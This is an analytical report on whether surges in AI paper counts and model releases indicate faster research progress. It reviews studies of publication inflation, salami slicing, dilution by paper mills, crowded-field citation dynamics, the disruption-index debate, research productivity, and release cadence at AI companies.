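Paper counts in other sciences were rising long before computers could draft papers. That history helps show how likely a surge of AI papers would be if research were not speeding up. People who study scientific publishing have documented three ways paper counts can grow without faster progress. Inflation is growth from more researchers and longer author lists. Splitting is dividing one study into several papers. Dilution is adding papers that contribute less than the average paper did before.

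### Inflation

Derek de Solla Price, who pioneered the measurement of science in the 1950s and 1960s, argued that scientific literature grows exponentially. His data for 1862–1961 gave a doubling time of 13.5 years (Pan, Petersen and colleagues, *The Memory of Science*, 2016). He expected the growth to level off eventually because people and money for research are limited.

*Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) fitted growth curves to publication counts from four databases, one of which reaches back to the seventeenth century. For all publications together, a single exponential curve up to 2018 gave growth of 4.10% a year, which doubles the count every 17.3 years. This curve fitted better than one that levels off, but a curve with a separate growth rate for each historical period fitted better still.

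| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| Since 1952 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

The growth rate of paper counts has risen before, in the early nineteenth century and after 1952. Bornmann and colleagues link the changes to industrialisation, economic depressions and the World Wars, but they did not test these explanations.

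The percentages describe the total number of papers ever published, which responds slowly to a change in yearly output. If yearly output has grown by 5% for a long time, the total is 21 times the latest year's output. If output then jumps by 40% in one year, the total grows by 6.7% instead of 5%. A short burst like arXiv's since 2024 would barely change the percentages, so the table can't show that such bursts are new.

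The choice of records also affects the measured growth rate. In an earlier paper with the same main title, *Growth rates of modern science* (2014), Bornmann and Mutz counted the works that later papers cite, by the year they appeared. In one of their fits, this number grew by 9.35% a year from about 1929 to 2002, then fell by a quarter every year, although science had not collapsed. Presumably researchers had had little time to cite the newest work.

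Most of the growth seems to come from an increase in the number of researchers. Pan and colleagues examined 32.6 million papers from 1965 to 2012 and found that annual output grew by about 4% a year. The research workforce in the countries they compared grew at least as fast, by 5–6% a year between 1997 and 2012. Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021) found in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* that the numbers of papers and authors on arXiv both doubled about every six years up to 2018, before the recent surge.

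Pan and colleagues use the word "inflation" for a related effect on citations. Reference lists lengthened by 1.8% a year and the total number of citations doubled about every 12 years, so each citation counted for less. A paper from 1965 needed about 50 citations within five years to reach the top 1%, and a paper from 2000 needed about 100. The share of natural science papers that nobody cited within five years fell from roughly 30% in 1980 to 10% in 2005. Citation inflation is another reason to doubt that the shrinking wait for a first citation, which Tang and colleagues found in AI, shows researchers taking up one another's ideas faster. When more papers appear and each cites more works, the first citation tends to come sooner anyway.

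It is harder to find out whether individual scientists publish more, because people who share a name are hard to tell apart in databases. To avoid this problem, Fanelli and Larivière (2016), in *Researchers' Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century*, followed only authors with three or more initials, who are rarely mistaken for anyone else. They tracked the first 15 years of the careers of 41,427 people who first published between 1900 and 1998. Papers per person rose in recent decades, but the number of co-authors rose faster, from almost none at the start of the century to between two and seven in nearly every discipline by its end. After adjusting for co-authorship, they found that output per person was highest in the first half of the century and declined afterwards. Since 1980 it has been flat or falling in most disciplines.

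The main source of error in Fanelli and Larivière's study makes this result more convincing. If their method mistakes two people for one, that "person" looks unusually productive, and such mistakes become more common as science grows, which would make output appear to rise. Another part of the method could hide an increase. Fanelli and Larivière divided each person's total by the average number of authors, instead of dividing the credit for each paper. For someone with a two-author paper and a ten-author paper, dividing each paper separately gives 0.6 of a paper (0.5 + 0.1), but dividing the two papers by the average of six authors gives only 0.33. This shortcut understates output most for people whose teams vary a lot in size. Counts of first-authored papers avoid the problem, and they showed no overall increase either.

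Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, extended the comparison to researchers who started publishing between 1996 and 2015. If *N* researchers write *P* papers with *k* authors each, the average CV lists (*P* × *k*)/*N* papers, so larger teams lengthen the average CV. Leibel split the credit for each paper among its authors, giving the most to the first and the second most to the last. On a three-author paper, the first author gets about 61%, the middle author 11% and the last author 28%. The table compares the first ten years of people who started in 1996–1999 with those of people who started in 2011–2014.

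| Field | Papers per person | Authors per paper | Output per person, with shared credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and materials | +46% | +62% | +8% |
| Earth and environment | +39% | +46% | −4% |
| Engineering | +44% | +47% | −3% |
| Health sciences | +40% | +56% | +1% |
| Life sciences | +22% | +39% | −9% |

The rise in chemistry disappeared when Leibel tried other reasonable choices of database and method, while the fall in the life sciences remained.

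Neither study covers China, and both follow only people who stayed in research for years. Dividing credit among authors also assumes that everyone listed did some of the work. *Beyond genuine collaboration* argues that part of the growth in author lists is strategic, and Fanelli and Larivière note that technicians and statisticians who once would not have been listed may now be. If so, some credit now goes to people who contributed little or whose work was previously uncredited, and the main authors' output may now be higher than these figures suggest.

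### Splitting

Complaints about splitting, or salami slicing, go back to at least 1981. That year, a commentary in *Science* reported that papers were getting shorter and that scholars preferred four short papers to one long one, according to *Evaluation by Citation*.

Suppose four researchers have a project with four findings, each of which takes ten weeks of research. A long paper takes six weeks to write, and a short one takes three.

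| | One long paper | Four short papers |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the project | 46 weeks | 52 weeks |
| Papers on each person's CV | 1 | 4 |
| Credit per person, fractional counting | 0.25 | 1 |
| Findings per year | 4.5 | 4 |
| First finding appears | week 46 | week 13 |

Splitting quadruples everyone's credit, although the team produces findings about 12% more slowly. Fractional counting doesn't remove the reward, because it corrects for shared authorship but not for thin papers. Faster writing makes splitting more attractive. If an AI assistant cut the writing time to one week for the long paper and half a week for each short one, splitting would delay the project by one week instead of six. This may partly explain arXiv's recent complaints about salami papers.

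But short papers can get findings to other researchers sooner. In the example, the first finding comes out 33 weeks earlier than it would have in the long paper and the fourth comes out six weeks later, but on average a finding comes out about 13 weeks sooner. If other teams are waiting for these results, the field could move faster even though the team publishing them has slowed down.

The measured cases are hard to interpret. Leibel describes a study of evolutionary biologists at France's national research centre, which found that junior researchers employed in 2015 had published almost twice as many papers as those employed in 2003. Some people took this as a sign of salami slicing, but larger teams could explain at least part of the increase. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) describes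 a clearer case, in which one research group submitted two papers on the same index of body shape to two journals at the same time. One paper linked the index to calcium deposits in the aorta and the other linked it to cognitive impairment, and both papers were accepted.

Fanelli and Larivière conclude that fears of widespread splitting are probably wrong or at least exaggerated, because splitting should have raised output per person and output did not rise. This is good evidence, but not conclusive:

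papers per researcher = findings per researcher × papers per finding

If findings have become harder to make, each researcher might produce 20% fewer and spread each over 25% more papers, which would leave the number of papers per researcher unchanged. Fanelli and Larivière suggest that the effort behind each paper may have grown, though they think it unlikely that papers became both fewer and poorer.

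The contents of papers are a more direct check on splitting. If splitting had been the main trend, papers should contain less than they used to. Leibel cites a historical analysis of the life sciences that found more figures, and much more supplementary material, in papers from 2013 than in those from the early 1990s. Brand also found no decline in content on arXiv up to 2025, so splitting probably explains little of the long-run growth.

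### Dilution

Dilution doesn't necessarily slow a field down. If a field publishes the same good papers and adds a thousand useless ones, it may progress as fast as before.

Citations give a rough idea of the long-run trend. *Research Explosion* (He, Sun and Lu, 2023) sorted 60.8 million papers from 1960 to 2015 by how many citations each received within five years. The number of papers with one to nine citations grew fastest, followed by the number with none. The number with ten or more grew slowest, and these papers made up 22% of the total. Since reference lists were getting longer, ten citations should have become easier to collect, so this slow growth suggests dilution. However, Pan and colleagues found that uncited papers became rarer in a more selective database, so the result may depend on which journals are counted. Citations also measure attention, which is not the same as contribution.

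A large output does not always mean poor work. *Quantity and/or Quality?* found that the most productive 6.3% of authors account for 53% of the papers in the most-cited 1%, or 47% with fractional counting.

The papers at the bottom of the range contribute nothing. Paper mills are businesses that mass-produce low-quality or fabricated papers and sell places on the author list. According to daily.dev's summary of *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025), the number of suspected paper-mill products doubles every 1.5 years, while the whole literature doubles every 15. According to the same summary, 0.25% of the editors at one large journal, *PLOS ONE*, had handled 30.2% of its retracted articles. A few editors can therefore let in a large share of the bad papers.

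A small component that grows this fast can make a whole count accelerate. Suppose paper mills produce 1% of papers at first, and honest research, which makes up the rest, grows by a steady 4.7% a year. The total grows by 5.3% in the first year. Six years later, the mills produce 11% of papers and the total grows by 10.6% a year, twice the initial rate.

Nobody knows the true share of fakes. *Fake publications in biomedical science* estimates 107,800 a year as of 2023, or 5.8% of biomedical papers, which it says is considerably higher than other estimates. Even if that figure is right, fakes are only a small part of the total. Some of their apparent growth may also be due to investigators getting better at finding them.

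Papers that use real data can dilute a literature too. Suchak and colleagues studied papers based on NHANES, a survey for which the US government interviews and examines about 10,000 people every two years. Anyone can download the data, and free software automates much of the analysis. The most recent survey has more than 700 variables, so an author can pick one possible cause and one disease, run a standard test, and write up any link that appears. Suchak and colleagues found an average of four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 by 9 October 2024. The rise had begun before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so chatbots cannot have started it, though they may have kept it going.

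Many of the reported links may be chance results. With the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05, someone who tests 28 variables unrelated to a disease should expect one or two to pass by chance. Suchak and colleagues took 28 papers that each linked something to depression and applied a stricter standard, meant for many tests run together. Only 13 of the links passed. Some of the other 15 may still be real, because a strict correction also rejects some real effects. But the 28 papers include only published tests, and the researchers may have run many more.

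In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) found 411 NHANES papers that repeated one another. These covered just 156 pairings of a possible cause with an outcome, so at least 255 of them repeated a pairing that another paper covered. Journals published 12 of these papers in 2022 and 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Some repetition can happen without copying, because if authors choose independently from the same list of topics, the number of pairs of papers on the same topic grows roughly with the square of the number of papers. A sixfold rise in formulaic papers could therefore produce an increase of this size by itself.

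But deliberate copying has become easy. Maupin and colleagues used language models to rewrite published papers into three new ones. Each took about two hours, and a leading plagiarism checker flagged none of them by its usual standards. They also show how dilution can mislead readers. One careful analysis of NHANES found that the link between vitamin D and depression disappeared after adjusting for diet and access to food. Three simpler papers reported the link, and together they have 30 citations, while the careful paper has two.

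All these papers need editors and reviewers, and Hanson and colleagues (2024) describe the burden this creates in *The strain on scientific publishing*. This can increase dilution, because a reviewer with too many papers to read is more likely to let a weak one through.

The COVID-19 pandemic shows that many weak papers can come with very fast progress. Suchak and colleagues concede that formulaic studies can help when a question is urgent, as many were in 2020. Leibel notes that many biomedical journals sped up their publishing. Some of the hurried work was bad. In June 2020, *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine* retracted prominent studies because nobody could verify the hospital data behind them. Yet scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and by December large trials had shown that vaccines worked and regulators had begun to authorise them.

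The number of papers would have surged whether or not the vaccines worked. Trials showed that they did work, by comparing how many people fell ill with and without the vaccine. Governments had paid for manufacturing in advance, companies could build on years of earlier vaccine research, and many scientists had put other work aside, so the vaccines' success didn't mean that medical research in general had accelerated.

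### What carries over to AI

Of the three patterns, inflation carries over to AI most clearly. In *Behind the Paper Explosion*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined computer science papers from 2010 to 2025 on arXiv, in a bibliography of formal publications, and among submissions to the AI conference ICLR. On arXiv, with fractional counting, an increase in the number of authors accounted for 98.9% of the growth in computer science papers between 2022 and 2025. For AI categories, the figure from 2010–2012 to 2023–2025 was 102.7%. It exceeds 100% because output per author fell slightly.

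But their averages obscure a change over time. The table divides arXiv's computer science authors by when they were active. The last row is calculated from the others.

| Authors | Number | Papers each, 2021 | Papers each, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active in both years | 68,081 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| New since 2021 | 203,928 | – | 0.33 |
| Back after an absence | 36,574 | – | 0.49 |
| Inactive by 2025 | 87,539 | 0.34 | – |
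| All active authors | 155,620, then 308,583 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

People who published in both years raised their output by 41%, but the overall average hardly moved because so many newcomers with low output arrived. This weakens the case that a flat average shows nobody is working faster. Part of the 41% probably reflects career progress, since researchers gain experience and funding over four years. Repeating the calculation for an earlier period would show how much. The gains were also very uneven. Among continuing authors who had ranked in the top 5% for first-authored papers, average output rose by about a third, while the median stayed at two papers a year. Li and colleagues suggest that unequal access to AI, or unequal skill in using it, may explain this.

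A rise in the number of authors doesn't rule out help from AI, either. If a chatbot lets someone finish a paper in a year when they would otherwise have published nothing, the calculation counts this as an extra author, not as more papers per author. About three-quarters of the people who first posted a computer science paper on arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere, so many of the new authors were not new to research.

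Researchers also move towards fashionable subjects. Singh and colleagues found that 66 of the 72 subjects they analysed fitted the same curve, in which a subject's share of arXiv rises quickly, peaks and then declines more slowly. Papers published before the peak received the most citations on average. Because Singh and colleagues chose only subjects that had already peaked, their curve can't be used to predict when AI will peak. Their results do suggest that the largest number of papers may come after the most influential ones.

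AI and biomedicine publish differently. *Analyzing the State of Computer Science Research with the DBLP Discovery Dataset* (Küll, 2022) compared several fields and found that only computer science and engineering publish more in conferences than in journals. Conferences have fixed deadlines, which may encourage researchers to submit whatever part of a project is ready. Conferences can also ask authors to review. If each paper needs three reviews and the average author writes half a paper a year, each author would write an average of one and a half reviews a year, however large the field becomes. Growth through new authors therefore need not overload reviewing, provided they are able and willing to review. For its 2027 meeting, ICLR will let an author appear on only one submission that has no eligible reviewer among its authors. Such a rule could lower the number of submissions without any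 change in the research.

AI experiments can be much cheaper than medical ones. Public benchmarks and downloadable models play a similar role to NHANES, since anyone can run a model on a benchmark and report the score without recruiting patients or waiting years for an outcome. Thin papers are therefore easier to produce than in most of biomedicine. Many are also easier to check, because another researcher can often repeat a small experiment in a day. Few academics can repeat the training of a leading model, which is far more expensive.

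The studies of splitting and dilution mostly concern people whose careers depend on their publication lists, whereas an AI company earns money from its models and may prefer to keep a useful method secret. Unlike a drug company, which has to show regulators its trial results before it can sell a medicine, an AI company can release a better model without disclosing its methods. A discovery that speeds up progress may therefore add nothing to the paper count.

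## Whether larger research fields advance faster

A rising paper count would still be a good sign of faster progress if fields that publish more also advanced faster. Each extra paper is another chance of an important idea, but researchers may be unable to keep up with everything their field publishes, and each advance may take more work than the one before. The evidence on the first problem comes mostly from citations, and the evidence on the second comes from measurements of technology, which bear more directly on AI.

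### Chu and Evans on crowded fields

Chu and Evans (2021) argue in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* that a very large number of new papers can slow a field's progress. They analysed 90.6 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and 1.8 billion citations from the Web of Science, a citation database that divides research into 241 subjects. They measured a field's size by the number of papers published in it in a year. Artificial intelligence was among the ten largest subjects.

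Chu and Evans argue that readers in large fields have too many new papers to weigh each on its merits, so they judge a paper by its relation to famous ones. A paper that doesn't fit with any of these is less likely to be published, read or cited. Authors therefore tie their work to the famous papers, which then gain even more citations. New ideas that arrive too quickly also compete with one another, which keeps any of them from spreading through the field. Chu and Evans compare this to a pile of sand. When grains fall slowly, one can occasionally set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they fall fast, many small slides interfere with one another and none spreads far.

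Citations were more unequal in larger fields. Chu and Evans measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a single paper gets them all. The coefficient reached about 0.5 in the largest fields, similar to that for income in the most unequal countries. The table shows how the shares changed as electrical and electronic engineering grew.

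| Papers per year | Citations to the top 0.1% | Citations to the top 1% | Citations to the bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

The most-cited papers also kept their places for longer in larger fields. Chu and Evans ranked the 50 most-cited papers in each subject and compared the order with the next year's, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation rose from 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in fields with 100,000. In the largest fields, yearly citations to papers in the top 1% did not fall. Citations to papers just outside the top 1% fell by about 17% a year, and citations to those further down fell by about a quarter.

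A new paper was less likely to ever reach the most-cited 0.1% of its field if many other papers came out in the same year. The top 0.1% contains more papers in a larger field, so a shortage of places can't explain this. In large fields, the few papers that succeeded did so quickly. Among papers from 1980, the median climb into the top 0.1% took nine years in a field with 1,000 papers a year and less than one year in a field with 100,000. Chu and Evans interpret the slower climb in the smaller field as a sign that readers discover a paper gradually, through other papers' reference lists. They think this process breaks down in large fields.

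Chance probably accounts for some of the difference in stability. A paper that averages four citations a year will often get two more or two fewer, a swing of 50%. For a paper that averages 400, the typical swing is about 20, or 5%. The top 50 papers in a small field have fewer citations, so their ranking changes more by chance. Chance also makes their citations seem to fall faster, because a paper at the top of a small field has often just had a lucky year.

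A bigger problem is that fields usually grow as they age. A young field may try many directions before it settles on a fruitful one, which then attracts more people. In that case the settled canon would cause the growth, not the other way round. Chu and Evans, in their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, concede that they cannot directly rule this out. In a regression that allowed for the year and for lasting differences between subjects, they found that a tenfold increase in papers was associated with a rise of 0.09 in the rank correlation, about as much as 15 years of ageing. A hundredfold increase would therefore add 0.18, whereas the simple comparison showed a difference of 0.49 between the smallest and largest fields. Size still matters in the regression, but much less than in the simple comparison.

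Following the same authors over time gives better evidence that readers are overloaded, because it rules out a new generation with different habits as the explanation. In electrical and electronic engineering, the same author's citations were about two percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 1% when the field was ten times larger.

It is less clear that a fixed canon means slow progress. Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) considers whether the most-cited papers describe popular methods, whose citations naturally grow with the number of scientists. According to a 2014 analysis, the most-cited paper of all describes a way to measure protein. The editorial rejects this explanation for physics and accepts Chu and Evans's conclusions. But Chu and Evans note that the most-cited paper in molecular biology dates from 1976 and has led the list every year since 1982. That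 paper also describes a way to measure protein, and the field has clearly advanced while it has held the top spot. The economist Joshua Graff Zivin told Axios for *New ideas are struggling to emerge from the sea of science* (2021) that it is not clear which balance of radical and incremental research benefits society most.

### The CD index and its critics

Chu and Evans also found that papers in larger fields were less "disruptive", a term that has a technical meaning here. The CD index (for consolidation and disruption) is an attempt to measure whether a paper replaces the work it builds on. It sorts later papers into those that cite only the paper in question, those that cite both it and at least one of its references, and those that cite only the references:

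CD = (paper only − both) / (paper only + both + references only)

A score of 1 means later authors cite the paper but not its sources, as if the paper had made them obsolete. A score of −1 means everyone who cites the paper also cites its sources. The invented example below shows one paper's score under three conditions.

| Condition | Cite paper only | Cite both | Cite references only | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
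| Complete records | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| The paper also cites a famous work | 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.2 |
| The database has lost the paper's references | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Its originality is the same in every row.

Chu and Evans found that the share of papers with a positive score fell from 49% in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 13% in fields with 100,000. The next table uses their figures for highly disruptive papers, those with a score in the top 5% overall. The last column is calculated from the other two.

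| Papers per year | Share that are highly disruptive | Number that are highly disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

So a field with a hundred times as many papers has about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. If the index accurately measures disruptiveness, large fields produce more disruptive work in total but much less per paper.

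Kedrick, Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different measure in *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025). They looked for papers that link two concepts but leave an unexplored region between them. One example is the 1994 demonstration that DNA molecules could solve a mathematical routing problem, which opened the field of DNA computing. Fast-moving fields such as medicine and computer science produce many of these papers, but the papers are a small share of each field's output because the fields publish so much else. Those fields also fill the gaps sooner.

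The dispute over disruptiveness began in 2023, when Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the CD index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and concluded that both had become far less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. The Economist reports that the finding came up in Congressional hearings and speeches by White House officials. The researchers did not conclude that breakthroughs had stopped. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, describes breakthroughs as a shrinking share of a fast-growing literature.

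Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced the decline to missing references. A bug in plotting software had left about 970,000 papers with a score of 1 out of the 2023 study's charts of the scores, although the averages included them. In a similar open database, 97% of the papers with a score of 1 had no recorded references. Holst and colleagues looked up 100 of these and found that 93 did cite earlier work, but the database was missing the references. Such errors were more common for older papers, which made the past look more disruptive than it was. Without the papers that scored 1, the decline for papers almost disappeared and the decline for patents shrank.

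In *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023), Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli instead blame the growth of reference lists. The more works a paper cites, the more likely it is to cite a famous one, and many later papers will cite the famous work without citing the paper. Those later papers increase the index's denominator but not its numerator, so scores move towards zero. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2025), the same team adjusted for the length of reference lists and found that disruptiveness rose slightly between 2005 and 2015, though they consider the trend no larger than noise. Their criticism also applies to Chu and Evans, because the large fields in that study tend to be recent ones, where papers have long reference lists.

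Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) reply in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the decline survives these corrections. When they used the critics' database and left out every paper without references, the average paper's disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. When they applied the critics' statistical model to the original data, disruptiveness fell by 0.082, nearly the gap between an average paper (0.040) and one that won a Nobel Prize (0.131). They found that about a fifth of the critics' sample was not research, including obituaries, book reviews and 456 *For Dummies* guides, which would not be expected to have references. Of the 100 papers the critics had looked up, 48 were also in the Web of Science, and 45 of those had their references recorded correctly there.

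*Nature* published the critique and a reply in August 2026. Neither side conceded, though the critics claim only, in their final title, that faulty data "can partially drive" the decline. Vincent Ginis, who led the critical study, told VUB, his university in Brussels, that the correction does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking either. Park and colleagues point to nearly 100 studies that found a decline, some of which did not use citations. But Park, Leahey and Funk helped write the inventory of those studies, *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), and many of the studies use the CD index or a variant.

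The reply makes a good case that some decline remains, but the decline is hard to interpret because most scores lie so close together. By Park and colleagues' figures, a rise of 0.082 would lift a middling paper to the 93rd percentile. The comparison with Nobel Prizes may therefore reflect how weakly the index separates great papers from ordinary ones more than how far science has fallen. The closeness of the scores also explains why faulty records matter so much. Papers with a score of 1 made up 4.3% of the original sample, which adds 0.043 to the average, slightly more than the score of Park and colleagues' average paper.

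Some critics doubt the concept behind the disruption index. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that researchers cite for many social reasons, which no accepted theory explains. A researcher may leave out an older source because a newer paper replaced it, or because citing the newer one is enough. Fixing the index is also hard. *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (2026) warns that scoring a paper against each of its references separately and then averaging the scores can make incremental work look disruptive.

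AI may be an exception to the decline. Park and colleagues cite several studies that found rising disruptiveness in young or fast-changing fields, including AI. This is consistent with rapid change, but the index can't show acceleration in time to be useful. It usually counts citations over five years, so papers from 2026 will not have final scores until 2031.

### Why progress can stay steady while research effort multiplies

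In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb avoided citations and measured technology directly. They defined

research productivity = rate of progress / effective number of researchers

The rate of progress is a percentage, such as the yearly growth in the number of transistors on a chip. The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a highly educated worker. Under this measure, money spent on equipment counts as if it had paid for more researchers, and rising salaries don't count as extra research effort.

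The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows roughly 35% a year with continuous compounding. Between 1971 and 2014 the rate hardly changed, but the research effort behind it grew 18-fold.

| | 1971 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in transistors per chip | 35% a year | 35% a year |
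| Effective researchers (1971 = 1) | 1 | 18 |
| Research productivity | 35 | 1.9 |

Those 43 years contain about 21 doublings. If the 18-fold increase is spread evenly over them, each doubling took about 14% more researchers than the one before. The industry kept its pace because its research effort grew by that much. If half as many researchers take twice as long, the 1971 workforce would have needed 36 years for the doubling that took two years in 2014.

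So research effort can multiply while progress stays steady, as long as each step takes proportionally more work than the last. The 18-fold increase in chip research effort over 43 years is about 7% a year. If each chip researcher had published at a constant rate, the number of papers would also have grown by about 7% a year, about as fast as Douglas and Verstyuk found for AI papers and patents, even though progress in chips did not accelerate.

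Researchers disagree about why advances become harder. Two common explanations, according to Axios, are that scientists have already made the easiest discoveries and that newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute. Duplicated work could also be a cause, since ten companies racing to solve the same problem pay for ten research teams but produce only one solution.

The result depends on measuring progress in percentages. The number of transistors on a chip doubled twenty-one times between 1971 and 2014, growing by a factor of about two million, so each researcher in 2014 added far more transistors than one in 1971. But percentage growth is the right measure for takeoff speed, because exponential growth in capability does not count as acceleration.

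Falling research productivity doesn't mean that AI progress must slow down. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have recently grown far faster than the 7% a year that kept Moore's law going, so AI progress could have accelerated even if each person achieved less. A human workforce can't grow this fast for long, because one that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years. The number of copies of an AI system could keep growing this fast if there were enough chips to run them, so automated research might overcome the rising difficulty that has absorbed most of the extra effort in older industries.

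### AI tools and the range of research topics

Even if AI helps individual scientists publish more, the field as a whole may not gain proportionally. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared AI's effects on individual scientists and on their fields in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. The final version covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences, including biology, physics and medicine. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods from their titles and abstracts, then checked it against experts' judgments. It identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

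Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior researchers who used AI led their first project 1.37 years sooner than those who didn't. Papers that used AI had on average 1.33 fewer authors, so larger teams do not explain the difference in output.

Selection might explain some of the difference, however. Suppose that 90 scientists each publish one paper a year, 10 scientists each publish ten, and AI has no effect on anyone's output. If a few of their 190 papers happen to use AI, about half will come from the prolific ten. The scientists who used AI would then average about 5.7 papers a year, three times the overall average of 1.9. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers to reduce this problem and still found a difference, but scientists who are about to become more productive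 may also be more willing to try new tools.

Hao and colleagues used embeddings to measure the range of topics, as Brand did. They sampled papers that used AI and papers that didn't, and measured how much of the embedding space each sample covered. The papers that used AI covered 4.63% less, and the gap appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Topics with plenty of data attracted the most research using AI. Brand similarly found that recent abstracts on arXiv have become more alike.

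A narrowing of 4.63% is small compared with a threefold difference in output, and it describes only papers that use AI, which are under 1% of the total. Papers that share any one tool would probably cover a narrower range of topics than papers in general. Most of the AI in the data was older machine learning, and Hao and colleagues call their results for language models preliminary. They left out computer science and mathematics, so they did not measure whether AI speeds up the development of AI.

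A field may also have good reason to narrow its focus. AI researchers have concentrated on language models because these kept improving, and much of the recent progress came from that focus. But they could overlook a better approach if its early results are worse.

### Methods that are easy to check

Overloaded readers hold back a new idea less when it is easy to test. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post about Chu and Evans's paper, finds their hypothesis very plausible but makes an exception for tools that a single researcher or small laboratory can check. Its examples are CRISPR, a gene-editing method, and deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks.

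Deep learning fits both the rule and the exception. For years most AI researchers had little interest in neural networks, and few people read papers about them. In 2012 a deep neural network called AlexNet entered the annual ImageNet image-recognition contest and had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the best rival. Researchers could see the improvement without accepting a new theory, and other groups could train similar networks on ordinary graphics cards. Within a few years neural networks dominated the contest.

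Chu and Evans found that papers that enter a large field's canon do so in under a year. Johan Chu, who led the study, told Axios that these papers' success is "predetermined socially rather than scholarly". In AI, a paper can also rise quickly because its method visibly worked. A crowded field may even help, because more people can test and improve a method once it has been shown to work.

This exception covers much of the research that makes AI models more capable. A company that hears of a cheaper way to train models can try it at a small scale and keep it if the results improve, whether or not anyone cites the paper. AI systems that read and test papers could further weaken the bottleneck Chu and Evans describe, since it depends on the limits of human attention. Ideas whose value shows only in very large experiments or after years of development would benefit less.

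Chip-making suggests that citation patterns reveal little about technical progress. Electrical and electronic engineering is Chu and Evans's main example of a field where attention settled on the same few papers as the field grew. During much of the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years. The field covers much more than chips, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that at least one of a field's main products can improve rapidly and steadily while citations stay concentrated on the same papers.

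Citation studies therefore suggest only that a large increase in AI papers need not bring a proportional increase in important ideas. This makes a surge of papers more likely even without acceleration, so the surge is weaker evidence of acceleration. But the studies can't show that AI capability is growing slowly, because a model's performance depends on the methods its developers use, not on how many researchers have noticed them.

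## Counts of AI model releases

Releases are more directly tied to AI capability than papers are, because a company has to train a working model before it can release one. But companies choose when to release a model and how large an improvement to wait for, so the number of releases can change while research continues at the same pace. Release cadence, the number of models that a company or the whole industry releases in a given time, has risen steeply since 2023. Some people attribute the rise to AI helping to build the next AI.

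### Mollick's argument and a test of it

Ethan Mollick (2026), a business professor who writes about AI, argued in June that if AI can improve itself even slightly, companies should be releasing models and products more often. He said this seemed to be happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI, and not at companies that had appeared to be catching up in 2025. Cheaper chips or greater demand should speed up every company's releases, so a rise at only two would suggest that those two have something the others lack.

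SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tested the claim the next day. It counted 44 distinct flagship models and major new versions that five companies had made public since the start of 2023, excluding point releases (small numbered updates) and minor variants. The yearly averages below are calculated from the totals.

| Company | Releases, January 2023 to June 2026 | Average per year | Releases in the last four quarters |
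|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 3.7 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 11 | 3.1 | 5 |
| Google | 8 | 2.3 | 4 |
| Meta | 7 | 2.0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 1.4 | 2 |

SwiftAlerts concluded that Anthropic had roughly tripled its yearly release rate and OpenAI had more than doubled its own, while the other three had not accelerated. Google is a doubtful case because its latest year was 1.75 times its average, a slightly higher ratio than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. SwiftAlerts treats this as a catch-up because Google released models at a steady pace until a burst in the spring of 2026.

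The counts are also small. If Anthropic's 13 releases had fallen at random across the 14 quarters, there would be about a 14% chance of six or more landing in the last four. The same calculation gives an 18% chance of five or more for OpenAI and a 17% chance of four or more for Google. All three happening together by chance would be unlikely, so releases probably sped up, but the evidence is about as good for Google as for OpenAI.

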